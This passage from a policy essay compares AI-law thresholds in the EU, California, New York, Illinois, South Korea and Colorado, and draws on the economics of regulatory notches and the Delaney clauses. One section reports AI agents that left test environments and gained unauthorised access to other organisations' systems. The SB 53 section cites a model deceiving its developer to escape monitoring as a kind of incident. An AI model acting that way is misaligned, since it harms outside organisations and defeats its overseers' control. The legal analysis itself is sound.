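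These laws considerably reduce the effect of foreclosure in the AI Act. Their protection is strong where a system uses personal data or endangers consumers, but weaker against software that harms groups of people through anonymous statistics, such as a tool a city uses to decide which neighbourhoods get repairs first.

### The agents that left their test environments

A dispute about OpenAI and Anthropic may soon show how these powers work in practice. In summer 2026, both companies disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, which it considered insufficient, and that it then sent formal requests for information.

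The Commission had already begun to use its new powers more widely. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. In October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

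So far this sequence follows the pyramid, with voluntary cooperation first and then compulsory requests. Formal investigations could come next. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open them that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

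The main legal obstacle is a set of exemptions for research. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. According to Stanciuc, legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, because both happened during testing. The people familiar with the Commission's plans replied that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

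If the models were already on the EU market, the exemption for testing before release is hard to apply, and the companies already had systemic-risk duties for any models classed as having systemic risk. If the models were not yet on the market, the companies have a stronger case for the exemption. The Commission could still point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. That wording would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt.

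The Commission could also argue that an agent with access to outside organisations is operating in the real world. This argument is weakened by the Act's definition of real-world testing, which covers testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, suggests that technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may remain part of development even when they involve deployment. By analogy, a security test could remain exempt even if it went badly wrong. But relying heavily on this analogy would be risky, because *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act can cover research despite its exceptions.

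The timing and location of an incident could also matter. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. The duties had applied for a year by then, so the Commission can probably ask about the incident, but OpenAI could contest a fine for conduct that predates the Commission's power to impose one. The Commission has also asked whether the agents affected any organisations based in the EU. If they did not, it will be harder to show a systemic risk "at Union level".

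Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the dispute as a question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The answer is yes or no, and it determines which remedies are available. If the exemption covers the tests, the Commission cannot fine the companies for them or order better containment, however serious the incidents were. It could still ask whether the companies' released models are secure and whether their risk assessments took account of what went wrong, and the companies might improve their test environments voluntarily. But the Commission would have to rely on persuasion without being able to penalize the companies for the tests, and Ayres and Braithwaite expected persuasion to work least well when no penalty backs it.

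## Do laws with several thresholds avoid all-or-nothing results?

Under the EU AI Act, a provider takes on four new duties at once when its model enters the systemic-risk class. California, New York and Illinois each impose duties in two steps. A company that trains a very large model takes on a few duties, and it takes on more if its revenue is also high. South Korea and Colorado instead attach duties to broad lists of sensitive uses.

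### California's two tests

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. This threshold is ten times the EU's, and Llama 3.1 405B falls well below it. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

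All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must report critical safety incidents to the state. They must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. These duties do not require a developer to look for dangers in its model.

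Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from using models internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

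Under EU law, the European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, and a provider can rebut the classification, but SB 53 has no equivalent provisions. California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks too, but left that problem to future legislation.

### How New York and Illinois differ

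New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two tests.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Every frontier developer (over 10^26 FLOP) | Model reports, incident reports, no misleading statements, whistleblower protection | The same, but no whistleblower protection | The same as California |
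| Large frontier developer (also over $500 million in revenue) | Adds a safety framework, risk summaries and an anonymous channel for staff | Adds a safety framework, risk summaries, registration and a share of the state's costs | Adds everything in the other two columns and a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
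| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Fine for other frontier developers | None | None | None |

New York reached this design by amending a law that had a single main threshold. The first version covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for training, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. She objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

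The amendment adopted California's revenue test. It made the regime milder for the largest companies by cutting the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). It also extended the regime slightly, giving light duties to frontier developers that the original spending test would have left out.

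Unlike the other two, New York's version lets the office that administers it make rules requiring further reporting or publication if the office finds that this would help safety and transparency. The wording does not limit such rules to large developers, so the office could perhaps require smaller ones to publish risk assessments without imposing the law's other requirements on them.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits only from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow. In Illinois, the auditor must be financially independent of the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's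 requirements, including following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass an audit that a competitor with a more ambitious framework fails.

### What California's expert report advised

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned advice on frontier AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill with a threshold of $100 million in training costs. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that "most risks vary continuously, whereas thresholds set discrete boundaries", and that a threshold has to rely on what people can measure, even when this captures the risk only partly.

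The report sorts possible measures by what they describe: the developer, the cost of the model, the model's abilities, or its effect on society. It recommends choosing a measure based on the purpose of the law. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, a test of company size may work. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they should prefer tests of those abilities.

Lawmakers may then change their choice depending on how early a developer can learn that the law covers it, how hard the measurement is to make, and whether outsiders can verify it. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to show why verification matters. When companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may conclude that it does not and do nothing.

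SB 53 follows much of this advice. It uses compute as a first filter and adds a second test, in line with the report's warning against relying on compute alone. It also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early and easily a developer can tell whether it is covered, and how verifiable the answer is. These criteria closely match the report's list of practical questions. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them.

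The revenue test fits the advice less well. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against general measures of company size because such measures can catch large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI, and can miss small companies with powerful models. SB 53 avoids the first problem, because a supermarket chain with huge sales is outside the law unless it trains a frontier model. The second problem remains, because a start-up with rich investors could afford to train a frontier model while it had little revenue. If 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, as the study for the Commission's research centre estimated, 10^26 would cost about $70 million at the same price.

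Revenue has practical advantages as a threshold. Companies already calculate it, accountants check it, and it is a reasonable guide to which companies can pay for a safety team.

### Two developers on either side of the revenue line

Suppose two fictional companies in California, Alder and Birch, have trained equally capable models using 2 × 10^26 FLOP each. Last year Alder had revenue of $490 million and Birch had $510 million. Birch must assess whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, apply safeguards based on the results and publish a summary. Alder only has to publish the basic facts about its model, and it doesn't have to mention such dangers if it has never tested for them.

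The remedies differ even more. If Birch fails to report a critical incident, California's Attorney General can seek a fine of up to $1 million. Alder has the same duty to report, but SB 53 provides no fine for breaching it. The Attorney General could try to rely on other state law, which SB 53 leaves intact. Alder's safety staff are also protected if they report the violation, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that in California they can sue over retaliation themselves. Because these are only indirect ways to enforce the duty, the middle tier is much weaker in practice than the law's text suggests.

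Whether two tests shrink the jump depends on the company. Suppose, again using invented figures, that the full set of duties costs $5 million a year and the basic set costs $500,000. Under a law with one compute threshold, every developer's costs would jump by $5 million at 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, a company with low revenue faces a jump of $500,000 at the compute line and another of $4.5 million if its revenue later passes $500 million. The larger of these is only a tenth smaller than the single $5 million jump.

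A company that already earns more than $500 million goes straight from no duties to the full set when it trains its first frontier model. For established technology companies, the two-tier law therefore works like a law with a single threshold, and they have no duties under it just below 10^26 FLOP. The second tier mainly gives growing AI companies time before the heavier duties begin.

The revenue test can also end duties when the risk has not changed. If Birch's revenue falls to $480 million, it stops being a large developer the following year. It could then drop its framework while still selling its model. This could be rare, since a company that trains frontier models may well expect its revenue to grow, but nothing in SB 53 prevents it.

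Other laws narrow the gap between the two companies. If both sell their models in the EU, both have all four systemic-risk duties, because that classification does not depend on revenue. Alder would then have to evaluate its model for Europe anyway, so it would save little by not doing so for California.

Within the upper tier, the state laws leave a lot of room for graduated requirements, but the companies write them. A large developer's framework must describe how it defines thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these thresholds may have several levels. Birch could promise stronger security at each higher level, which would track risk more closely than compute or revenue does. But Birch also chooses how demanding the levels are. The $1 million fine for breaking its own framework gives it a limited reason to promise less, since the fine is about 0.2% of its revenue.

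The duty to report incidents adds another yes/no test. Most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's network and did modest damage without such deception, neither company would have to report it. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a narrow definition so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. They also suggested that more severe incidents could require more documentation, a graduated approach that SB 53 does not use.

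### South Korea's separate tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses two independent tests. One covers "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that offer it must manage its risks, protect users and arrange human supervision. The other sets a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and brings duties to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Each test is still all-or-nothing, but having two means that a small hiring tool can trigger duties under the first and a very large general model under the second.

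The gradation is mainly in the remedies. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so that companies could learn the rules. After that, a company that neglects its high-impact duties can expect an order to stop or correct the breach, then a fine if it ignores the order. This resembles the lower part of the enforcement pyramid in the previous section. The top is weak because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

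### Colorado's high-risk law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was much broader. It classed an AI system as high-risk if the system made, or was a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" about a person in education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It exempted narrow procedural tasks, as in the EU, so the CV-ranking tool would have been high-risk and the CV organiser probably would not.

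An employer using the ranking tool would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess the tool's impact every year. It would also have had to notify applicants, explain rejections and offer an appeal. The law allowed some flexibility, because the risk programme only had to be reasonable for the employer's size and how the system was used.

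None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the National Law Review reported. In August 2025, after businesses complained about the act's complexity, lawmakers moved its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court then blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit was pending.

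On 14 May, Polis signed a replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the label "high-risk" but keeps a yes/no test that draws nearly the same line. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, including by scoring or ranking people. The ranking tool is still covered, and a tool that only organises information for a person to review is still not covered. Legal services are no longer on the list. An article on Mondaq points out that the new law is wider in one respect, because it removes exemptions for some federally regulated companies.

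Lawmakers cut the duties much more than they narrowed the category. The employer no longer needs a risk programme or yearly impact assessments. It must tell applicants about the tool, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection, and let them correct wrong data. It must also offer human review, but only as far as is "commercially reasonable". These duties help applicants who already suspect a mistake. They are less useful against a bias that no single applicant can see, which an impact assessment might have found.

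### Did Colorado abandon the category or yield to pressure?

Colorado's experience is some evidence that expensive duties are hard to defend when they apply to everyone in a broad category. Lawmakers could have kept impact assessments only for the most serious decisions, such as those about health care, but they removed them for every covered use, from hiring to public benefits. Colorado is weak evidence that broad yes/no categories themselves fail, because the category largely survived.

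Political pressure mattered too. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the change to worries about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and in the EU's delay. These worries led to a bipartisan committee, whose report recommended the new approach. Lawmakers also had little time for a finer adjustment, with a court order in place and the start date weeks away.

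But federal pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Polis asked for changes in 2024, before the Trump administration took office, and CBS News reports that lawmakers had been working on a revision since then. Illinois also passed its frontier law in 2026, despite federal hostility to state rules, and made it stricter than California's. One likely reason for the difference is the number of companies affected. The frontier laws place their heaviest duties on a handful of wealthy developers, while Colorado's would have reached ordinary employers, lenders and insurers, many of which had never built an AI system.

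## How do companies respond to a sharp line?

A company near a legal line can often choose which side to be on. It might train a smaller model, drop a feature, describe its product differently or stop hiring. Each option has drawbacks, which the company will weigh against the burden of the rules that apply past the line.

### Notches and gradual rates

Economists call a sharp line a notch, a point where a tiny change in size or output causes a jump in cost. Income tax shows how a notch differs from a gradual rise in cost. Suppose people pay 10% tax on incomes up to 1 million rupees. If anyone above that level pays 11% on their whole income, earning one more rupee raises the tax bill from 100,000 to just over 110,000 rupees. If the 11% applies only to the part above 1 million, the extra rupee adds 0.11 rupees in tax.

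*Behavioral Responses to Notches* studies Pakistan's income tax, which had notches of the first kind at the time. The paper explains that such jumps give people a very strong reason to stay just below each line, which leaves a gap in the distribution of incomes just above it. A change that affects only the rate on additional income gives a much weaker incentive and leaves no gap.

The same logic applies to a company. In another invented example, expanding a product would bring its maker €4 million in extra value but take it across a line that triggers €6 million in compliance costs. Expanding would lose the company €2 million, so it stops just short of the line. Suppose instead that the law introduces the same duties in three steps of €2 million each, and that this expansion reaches only the first step. The company then expands, gains €2 million and carries out some of the duties, whereas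 under the single line it would neither grow nor take on any of them.

The spacing of the steps matters, because an expansion that reached all three would again cost €6 million and the company would not expand. Steps are also not always safer. If the larger product is much more dangerous and the first set of duties does little to reduce that danger, the public may be better off if the company does not expand.

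Companies respond to notches in product rules too. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied a US tax on cars with high fuel consumption and the fuel-economy labels that cars must carry. They found that carmakers fine-tuned cars' fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment. A small improvement was worth making if it took a car across a line, but a car slightly further away gained nothing from it.

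### French firms at 50 employees

The best-known study of a notch in company size is *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), which uses the 50-employee line in French law to estimate the cost of the duties that begin there. Firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with their staff, among other duties. The study uses tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million a year, and bases its main results on roughly 200,000 manufacturers.

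The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but French tax records show a break at 50 employees. Too many firms report 49 employees or slightly fewer, and too few report between 50 and about 58. Above that range the number falls smoothly again, but there are fewer firms than the numbers below 50 would predict. The economists interpret the excess just below 50 as firms that stopped growing to avoid the duties. They take the shortage of larger firms as a sign that the duties raise the cost of every worker by as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

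The jump in cost at the line is surprisingly small. By one estimate, the duties cost a firm with exactly 50 employees about a fifth of one worker's yearly wage, and the cost rises with each further employee.

The estimated total loss is 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Critics of thresholds often cite these figures, but they mostly measure the effects of the duties rather than of the threshold. With flexible wages, nearly all of the 1.3% is the cost of complying with the duties, and the output lost because firms are the wrong size is only 0.02% of GDP. Without flexible wages, much of the additional loss comes from unemployment, because wages do not fall enough to offset the cost of the duties. A law that phased in equally expensive duties would remove the bulge at 49, but it would probably still cause most of the loss. The estimate leaves out wider benefits of the duties,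 such as lower public healthcare costs if the safety committees prevent accidents.

### Did the firms stay small or only say so?

A later study, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), casts doubt on the bulge at 49. When staff are counted from payroll records, which employers can't easily manipulate, the bulge disappears. The share of firms that declared fewer employees than they had rose from about 50% to 70% around the line, and firms were especially likely to understate by exactly the number that brought them down to 49.

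Firms faced no tax penalty for reporting a wrong headcount on a tax return. The headcount that legally counts was hard to calculate and not public, so unions and employees often had only the declared figure to go by. The share of firms with a works council rose from around 25% to 60% once the declared workforce passed 49, so in practice the duty to have one depended on the headcount the firm declared.

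Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much. They pointed to heavy fines for lying to the authorities and to signs that firms had really changed their behaviour. Just below the line, for example, employees worked about 3.6% more hours than expected, which suggests that some firms used overtime instead of hiring. They also report similar cost estimates from payroll data, because the estimates depend mainly on the shortage of larger firms.

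The payroll count is the better evidence on the spike because it measures the workforce directly. Some firms may still have held back from hiring, but the count weakens the cost estimate, which assumes that firms above the line carry out their duties, when many apparently did not.

Misreporting size to avoid a threshold does less economic harm than actually staying below it, because the firms still grow and hire, but it is a worse problem for a safety regulator. A developer that trains a smaller model to avoid a duty may end up with a less capable model, whereas one that trains the larger model and understates its size creates the full risk without the safeguards.

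### What carries over to AI

The French findings are most relevant where AI companies assess themselves. Providers decide whether their own products are exempt from the EU's high-risk class, and they estimate their own training compute. The French payroll data were reliable because social security contributions depended on them and errors could be expensive. Regulators could similarly check a developer's compute estimate against records kept for other reasons, such as cloud computing bills.

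The bunching seen in France carries over less well to the training of large models. France had hundreds of thousands of firms that could adjust their size by one employee at a time, while only a few companies train the largest models, and they plan their training runs long in advance. A developer that intends to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have to give up about 97% of its compute to get below the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP. Its model would compete with those of an earlier generation, and losing customers to rivals would probably cost far more than complying with four safety duties.

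A developer has more reason to stay under the line when its plans are close to it. A developer that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could avoid the presumption by using 17% less compute. Such a small cut would hardly change what the model can do, so the public would be little safer while losing the protection that the duties provide.

A second French study suggests that a line may also affect the kind of innovation companies attempt. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, estimate that the rules that begin at 50 employees reduce innovation in France by about 5.4%, and that only incremental innovation falls. A firm just below the line has little reason to make a small improvement that would push it over, but a breakthrough can earn far more than the duties cost. If AI developers reason in the same way, a compute threshold would discourage modest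 models near the line and have little effect on the most ambitious ones. Askenazy and colleagues' warning also applies here, because they list an earlier version of this study among those that assume full compliance.

### Is there evidence of AI companies avoiding the lines?

There is very little evidence so far of how companies respond, and there seem to be no documented cases of a developer keeping a training run below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, and two of them more than 10^26. The EU had published its threshold of 10^25 FLOP the year before, so it did not stop developers from building larger models.

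That doesn't rule out a few companies deliberately staying below the threshold. There are so few models, spread over such a wide range of compute, that a small cluster just below 10^25 would be almost impossible to distinguish from chance. Outsiders also have to estimate the compute of many models, and their errors may be larger than the gap they would be looking for.

Evidence about products is just as limited. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that companies will design systems around regulatory categories, and that some will split up or rebrand high-risk systems without making them much safer. This is plausible and resembles the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues warn about, but Paz offers no data. Most providers have also had little reason to change anything yet, because the EU has postponed its high-risk duties.

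Sellers of ordinary AI products seem more likely to respond to a sharp line than developers of the largest models. There are far more of these sellers, many of their products are close to the boundary, and changing a product's description costs very little. Fines for deliberate misclassification discourage this only if an authority looks at the product.

Some product changes would be welcome. If the maker of a CV-ranking tool removes the ranking to escape the high-risk class, applicants no longer face an automated score, which is part of what lawmakers wanted. If the maker only renames the ranking a "sorted view", applicants gain nothing. The EU database may eventually give a first indication of which response is more common, because providers must register exempt systems as well as high-risk ones. If providers claim exemptions for a very large share of registered systems, that would be a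 reason to inspect some of them. But the database won't include products that their makers say were never on the high-risk list.

### How the Digital Omnibus softened a notch

Many EU laws have lighter requirements for small and medium-sized companies, and a company loses this relief when it grows beyond 250 employees. Portugal Global's *EC proposes to cut in annual administrative cost for companies* calls this a "cliff-edge" that can discourage growth. To address this, the European Commission defined a new category, small mid-caps, for companies that have outgrown the smaller class but have fewer than 750 employees, and either turnover of up to €150 million or assets of up to €129 million. Nearly 38,000 companies in the EU qualify.

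The AI Act originally had the same cliff-edge. In recital 6 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union explains that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of smaller companies, and that extending relief to them should make the transition smoother. Small mid-caps get simpler documentation, lower maximum fines for most breaches, and priority access to the AI Office's regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop and test systems under supervision, but they do not get the simplified quality management system. A growing company therefore loses some relief when it becomes a small mid-cap and the rest when it outgrows that category, much like the steps in the invented example.

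Crossing the second line can still sharply raise a company's maximum fine. A small mid-cap with turnover of €150 million faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million for breaching a duty on high-risk AI systems. If it grows to 750 employees and leaves the category, the maximum becomes €15 million, even if its product and turnover stay the same. Actual fines can be lower, so this matters less than a jump in yearly costs would.

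The line may also differ from one law to another. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) reports a provisional deal in June to set the small mid-cap limit for several other EU laws at 1,000 employees, with higher financial ceilings. The AI Act refers to the Commission's earlier definition. Unless that changes, a company with 900 employees could be a small mid-cap under financial law and a large company under the AI Act.

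All of this relief depends on the size of the company. The notch between high-risk and other systems remains, so a company with 400 employees that adds ranking to its CV organiser still takes on every high-risk duty at once, though some in a simpler form.

### An investor's case for revenue thresholds

Companies and their investors can also respond to a line by asking lawmakers to move it. The venture capital firm a16z prefers lines based on revenue, as in California's two-tier law. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) makes the case on the firm's website. The firm has an obvious interest in the result because it invests in technology start-ups. In the French study, small firms gained the most from a size threshold because they escaped the duties while wages fell.

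Their strongest argument is that nobody can say exactly what a model cost to train. If one developer spends $10 million refining a model that cost another developer $40 million, it is unclear which figure should count. They estimate that up to 90% of the cost comes before the final training run, in research and failed attempts. For one small DeepSeek model built on Meta's Llama, they estimate that the final run cost under $1,000 and all the research behind it cost close to $1 billion. A threshold of $100 million could include or exclude the same model depending on which costs are counted.

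They are less convincing on compute. They argue that compute thresholds soon go out of date, but their main example is a proposal to require approval for models with more than 1 billion parameters, which limits a model's size rather than its training compute. The EU also has rules for which compute to count when several companies work on one model, although those rules are complicated.

Appenzeller and Perault argue that revenue shows which companies can afford lawyers and auditors, and that it comes only after a product has succeeded. A revenue threshold is also unlikely to stunt growth. In the previous section's invented example, a developer that passes $500 million in revenue takes on another $4.5 million in yearly costs, less than 1% of that revenue. Appenzeller and Perault consider the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal far too low. They say the $100 billion threshold in a Texas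 proposal, 200 times California's, would still probably separate start-ups from larger providers.

The main objection, as with California's revenue test, is that revenue does not track danger. Appenzeller and Perault themselves write that in AI "small teams build costly models". They present revenue as a way to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it, but a company's total sales do not show whether customers use its model to write advertisements or to attack computer networks. Some dangers also arise before a model earns anything. If a new developer's agent escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026, a law that covered only companies with high revenue would not apply to that developer.

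## Have all-or-nothing laws in other fields led to too little or too much regulation?

Regulators also change their behavior around sharp legal thresholds. If classifying a substance as dangerous obliges an agency to impose very strict limits on it, officials may delay the classification, much as a French employer may delay hiring a fiftieth worker.

The policy analyst John Mendeloff made an early version of this argument in *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) and developed it in a 1988 book, *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein included it in "Paradoxes of the Regulatory State" (1990). An agency overregulates when it sets a limit so strict that the last part of the protection isn't worth its cost. It underregulates when it ignores a danger worth limiting. An agency can do both at once if it is very strict about a few substances and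 never regulates the rest.

Mendeloff compared an agency that issues one rule a year, cutting exposure to a substance by 95%, with an agency that issues five, each cutting exposure to a different substance by 50%. If every substance kills 100 workers a year (an invented figure) and deaths fall in proportion to exposure, the first agency prevents 95 deaths and the second 250. The second approach would probably also cost less per death prevented, because each further cut in exposure tends to cost more than the one before.

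His example was a workplace limit on acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics. Lowering exposure from 20 parts per million to 2 cost an average of $3.5 million per cancer death prevented, but he thought the final step from 3 to 2 cost at least twice as much per death. Someone who valued preventing a death at $3.5 million should therefore support the limit of 2 only if no limit between 20 and 2 was available.

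Strictness could lead to inaction in several ways. Officials who expect a rule to do more harm than good may prefer no rule. Companies are more likely to challenge strict rules in court, so the agency spends longer gathering evidence. Politicians may also lose patience as the total cost grows. Mendeloff suspected that many people who would accept spending $1 billion to prevent 100 cancers would refuse to spend $100 billion to prevent 10,000, although the cost per cancer prevented is the same.

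Mendeloff admitted that the evidence for his argument was much weaker than the logic. The agencies were young and short of scientists, and they often did not know how dangerous a chemical was. A later episode at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates US workplaces, suggests that having to justify each limit separately was also an obstacle. In 1989, OSHA tried something close to what Mendeloff had recommended and set milder limits for 428 substances in a single rule, mostly by borrowing existing professional recommendations. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk and a feasible limit for each substance.

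### The Delaney clauses

The US Congress adopted the Delaney Clause, a ban on cancer-causing additives, for food additives in 1958, colour additives in 1960 and residues of animal drugs in 1968. The Food and Drug Administration can use its judgment in deciding what the tests show, but if it finds that an additive causes cancer in people or animals, it must refuse approval, however small the risk or large the benefit.

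The clause became harder to apply as science improved. Merrill (1988), in *FDA's Implementation of the Delaney Clause*, explains that chemists learned to detect smaller traces and that wider testing found more substances that cause tumours, some of them already popular. Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel in the 1970s, thought these changes gave officials "irresistible incentives" to reinterpret or ignore the clause.

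Regulators found several ways to avoid imposing a ban. The FDA approved the dye Green No. 5 although it contained a cancer-causing impurity, reasoning that the dye as a whole did not cause cancer in animals. An appeals court accepted this reasoning in 1984. The agency also declined to ban methylene chloride for decaffeinating coffee, although it conceded that the chemical caused cancer in animals. These decisions are more direct evidence that severe consequences influence how a law is interpreted than anything in the EU's guidelines on banned AI practices.

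In 1986, the FDA went further and approved two cosmetic dyes that it had found to cause cancer in animals. Government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. The FDA claimed an inherent power to disregard trivial risks, meaning those below one in a million.

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit rejected this exception "with some reluctance". The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, they cited an estimate that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural toxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. But they concluded that Congress had meant the rule to be rigid, because it had left the FDA discretion over every danger from dyes except cancer.

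They also explained why a legislature might want such a rule. Cancer alarmed the public, and several members of Congress thought that dyes had little value beyond appearance, so banning too many seemed almost harmless. If the rule turned out badly, the FDA could ask Congress to change it. Congress seems to have missed that a manufacturer might replace a weak carcinogen with a dye that was more dangerous in another way. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of a banned dye with a cancer risk of one in 20 million and a lawful, toxic substitute with a risk of one in 10 million.

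Pesticides raised the same problem on a larger scale. For raw food, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. In processed food, the Delaney clause applied if the residue became more concentrated than the raw-food limit allowed, as it can when grapes dry into raisins. In 1988, the EPA announced that it would tolerate such residues if the cancer risk was negligible. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit set aside the EPA's decision to keep allowing four pesticides on this basis. The EPA had argued that its policy was more sensible than the statute, but the court replied that only Congress could change the statute.

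The Supreme Court left the decision standing in February 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, EPA officials thought at least 32 pesticides might be banned. The EPA moved slowly. GAO, the congressional audit office, reported that by 1994 the EPA had proposed to revoke the processed-food limits for the pesticide uses named in the case, but had not revoked the matching raw-food limits, even though its own policy required it to.

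In the summer of 1996, both chambers of Congress passed a reform within two days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation*, the new law took pesticide residues out of the Delaney clause and applied one standard, "a reasonable certainty of no harm", to raw and processed food. For cancer, the House committee expected the EPA to keep treating a lifetime risk of up to one in a million as negligible. The FDA had tried to use the same figure for dyes.

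The reform was stricter in other ways. The EPA now had to consider a person's total exposure to a pesticide, protect infants and children, and review every existing limit within ten years. The reform therefore relaxed the rules on tiny cancer risks but covered more of the other dangers, roughly the trade Mendeloff had proposed. Growers and environmental groups both supported the reform, perhaps because the 1992 ruling had made the old position unworkable for growers.

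### Did the Delaney clauses leave people unprotected?

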